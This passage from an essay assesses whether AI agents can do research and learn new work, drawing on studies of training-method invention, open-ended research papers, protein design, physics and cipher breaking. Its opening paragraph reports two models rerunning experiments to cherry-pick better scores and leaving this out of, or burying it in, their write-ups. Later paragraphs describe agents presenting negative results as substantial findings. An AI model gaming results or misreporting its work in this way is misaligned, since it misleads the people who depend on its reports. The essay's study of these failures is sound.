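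Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance, so the best of several runs will look like an improvement even if the method does nothing. With a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The models' reasoning shows that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

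This kind of invention tests abilities that a known task may not. A model can fix a familiar kind of bug just by picking the right technique from those it has. To invent a training method, it has to decide which ideas are worth an expensive experiment, notice when a result means the whole approach is wrong, and recognise something useful that no textbook describes. If it succeeds, it must have done more than recall stored answers.

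A model's failure to invent a training method is less informative, because very few people can invent one either, and a new employee can master a job in a month without inventing anything. SDPO is also an unusually strong human result to compare against. Epoch AI chose it because it worked, and most attempts by human researchers to improve on a good method probably fail too. A fairer test would give ten human teams who hadn't seen SDPO the same task and the same 3,000 chip-hours, then compare the models with the typical team.

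With a different set-up, AI has found better training methods. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that had language models propose ideas, tested many of them automatically and used the results to guide the next round. The system found a method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for standard GRPO. This suggests that models can improve training methods when they get many attempts and a program can score each one. It doesn't show that they would do as well against SDPO, since standard GRPO may have been easier to beat than Epoch AI's starting point.

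### Two research questions without an answer key

Unlike work on training methods, much research has no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about personas and the other was about TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question, $3,000 of computing credit for the model, further credit for experiments, and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would any other submission.

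The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The papers scored highest on originality, with 3 and 2 out of 4, and lowest on quality and clarity.

The agents proposed research directions much like the ones the human authors had followed. They tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, got negative results and presented them as substantial findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. They spent less than half of the $3,000, even though they could see what was left and their instructions encouraged them to use it. Neither paper kept to the conference's length limit.

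The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including copies of themselves. In dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats rather than running better experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, and nearly all the same problems appeared, so the original harness is less likely to be the cause. Two papers are still very few, and the reviewers, who were the original authors, knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But blind review has problems too. When NeurIPS gave the same submissions to two separate committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A company could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the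 ones that got in. The original authors had spent months on these questions, and few other people were as well placed to judge whether the agents had made progress.

All of these models now have successors. The tests show what the best public agents could do in mid-2026, and newer agents may well do better, as Fable 5.2 did on Epoch AI's office tasks.

### Proteins, physics and old ciphers

The general-purpose models that struggle with these tasks have had some remarkable successes in other fields. These successes are good evidence of breadth, because one model can now work on both biology and a nineteenth-century letter, whereas AlphaZero needed a new network for every game. It is less clear how much the models learned while doing this work.

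OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-6 models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job that usually requires specialised biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to five different targets. About 11% of the designs worked, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*. Specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. Because the proteins were new, the model couldn't have just copied their designs, but it could apply what it had read in the large published literature on how proteins fold and bind. The 11% success rate measures the model's skill at designing proteins. It would be evidence of learning if the rate rose from, say, 5% to 30% as the model studied its own failures.

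*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. It got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. A typical calculation would take a world expert up to about a day. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong until the researchers found mistakes in the human solutions. Since the calculations were unpublished, Astra can't have memorised the answers. But it probably didn't have to learn a new domain either. The problems were well defined, and a physicist would solve them by combining known methods, which a model trained on most of physics should be good at. More open-ended physics may also be within reach, since *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the field.

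Historical ciphers are the most interesting case for general learning. AFP's *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026) reports that Carter Church, an engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, said in October that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September.

Each cipher has a key that the model has to work out from the text. Even a simple cipher that swaps the 26 letters of the alphabet has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. A solver can't try them all, so it has to narrow them down using knowledge of things like French spelling and what generals wrote about. So the model used a great deal of knowledge from training to learn something that wasn't in its training. The key was then a concept it could reuse to read any other letter in the same cipher. Still, a key is much less to learn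 than a profession, and the model may have read plenty about how people break ciphers. In projects like Church's, the person may also have supplied some of the ideas.

These cases and the year's results in mathematics show that one model can reach expert level in several fields that have little in common. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an AGI, defining AGI as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. This definition deliberately leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one of many tasks. A model could meet the definition by knowing a great deal about every field, without being able to learn a new one quickly.

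### Why does the work fall short?

An agent that hands in a poor report might lack knowledge of the subject or the employer, make bad decisions despite having that knowledge, or learn too slowly from its mistakes. Each failure has a different remedy and would mean something different for general learning.

Missing knowledge is the easiest explanation to test, because researchers can supply it and see what changes. Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the full text of the SDPO paper, but the model's method still didn't match the original. Two newer models, which already seemed to know the paper, also fell short. GPT-6 Astra did best, by rebuilding part of SDPO without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it, but gave up after several experiments went badly. So knowing the idea wasn't enough, although the models may have lacked practical details that SDPO's researchers never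 wrote down.

Missing context about the employer is harder to rule out. Fable 5.1's crowded chart is some evidence against it, since the model had plenty of examples of what Epoch AI wanted. But a staff designer has also had months of comments from colleagues, which the finished charts don't include. The two Claude models that worked at a contractor's level on the data centre may have been held back by a contractor's lack of inside knowledge, or Epoch AI may simply expect less of contractors. Testing a skilled outsider with the same files and tools would settle much of this. If the outsider also scored 65%, missing context would explain most of the shortfall, whereas a score of 95% would mean that the model was missing something else.

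The evidence for poor judgement is the most direct. You don't need inside knowledge of Epoch AI to see that a run cut off by its own token limit is no evidence of a model's ability. The research agents had internet access, enough money and a list of their paper's faults, but they still didn't change their plan. They could recognise a weak experiment when they reviewed it, so they seem to have had trouble acting on that knowledge over several days. Context can't explain this failure, and missing knowledge doesn't explain it well either.

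None of these studies measures how much an agent improves as it repeats the same kind of work, so they can't show whether the models learn slowly. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment got repeated feedback and used it poorly, but this was within one project, and there was no person starting fresh for comparison. Poor judgement and slow learning may also be partly the same problem. Researchers learn from years of failed experiments which ones are worth running, but the judgement of an agent with fixed weights and no notes doesn't improve from one project to the next.

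To tell slow learning from missing context, Epoch AI could give an agent and a newly hired designer the same 20 charts to make, with an editor's comments after each. If both start at 60% and the designer reaches 95% by the last chart while the agent is still at 62%, the agent is learning slowly. If the agent instead jumps to 95% as soon as it reads the house style guide, it was only missing context.
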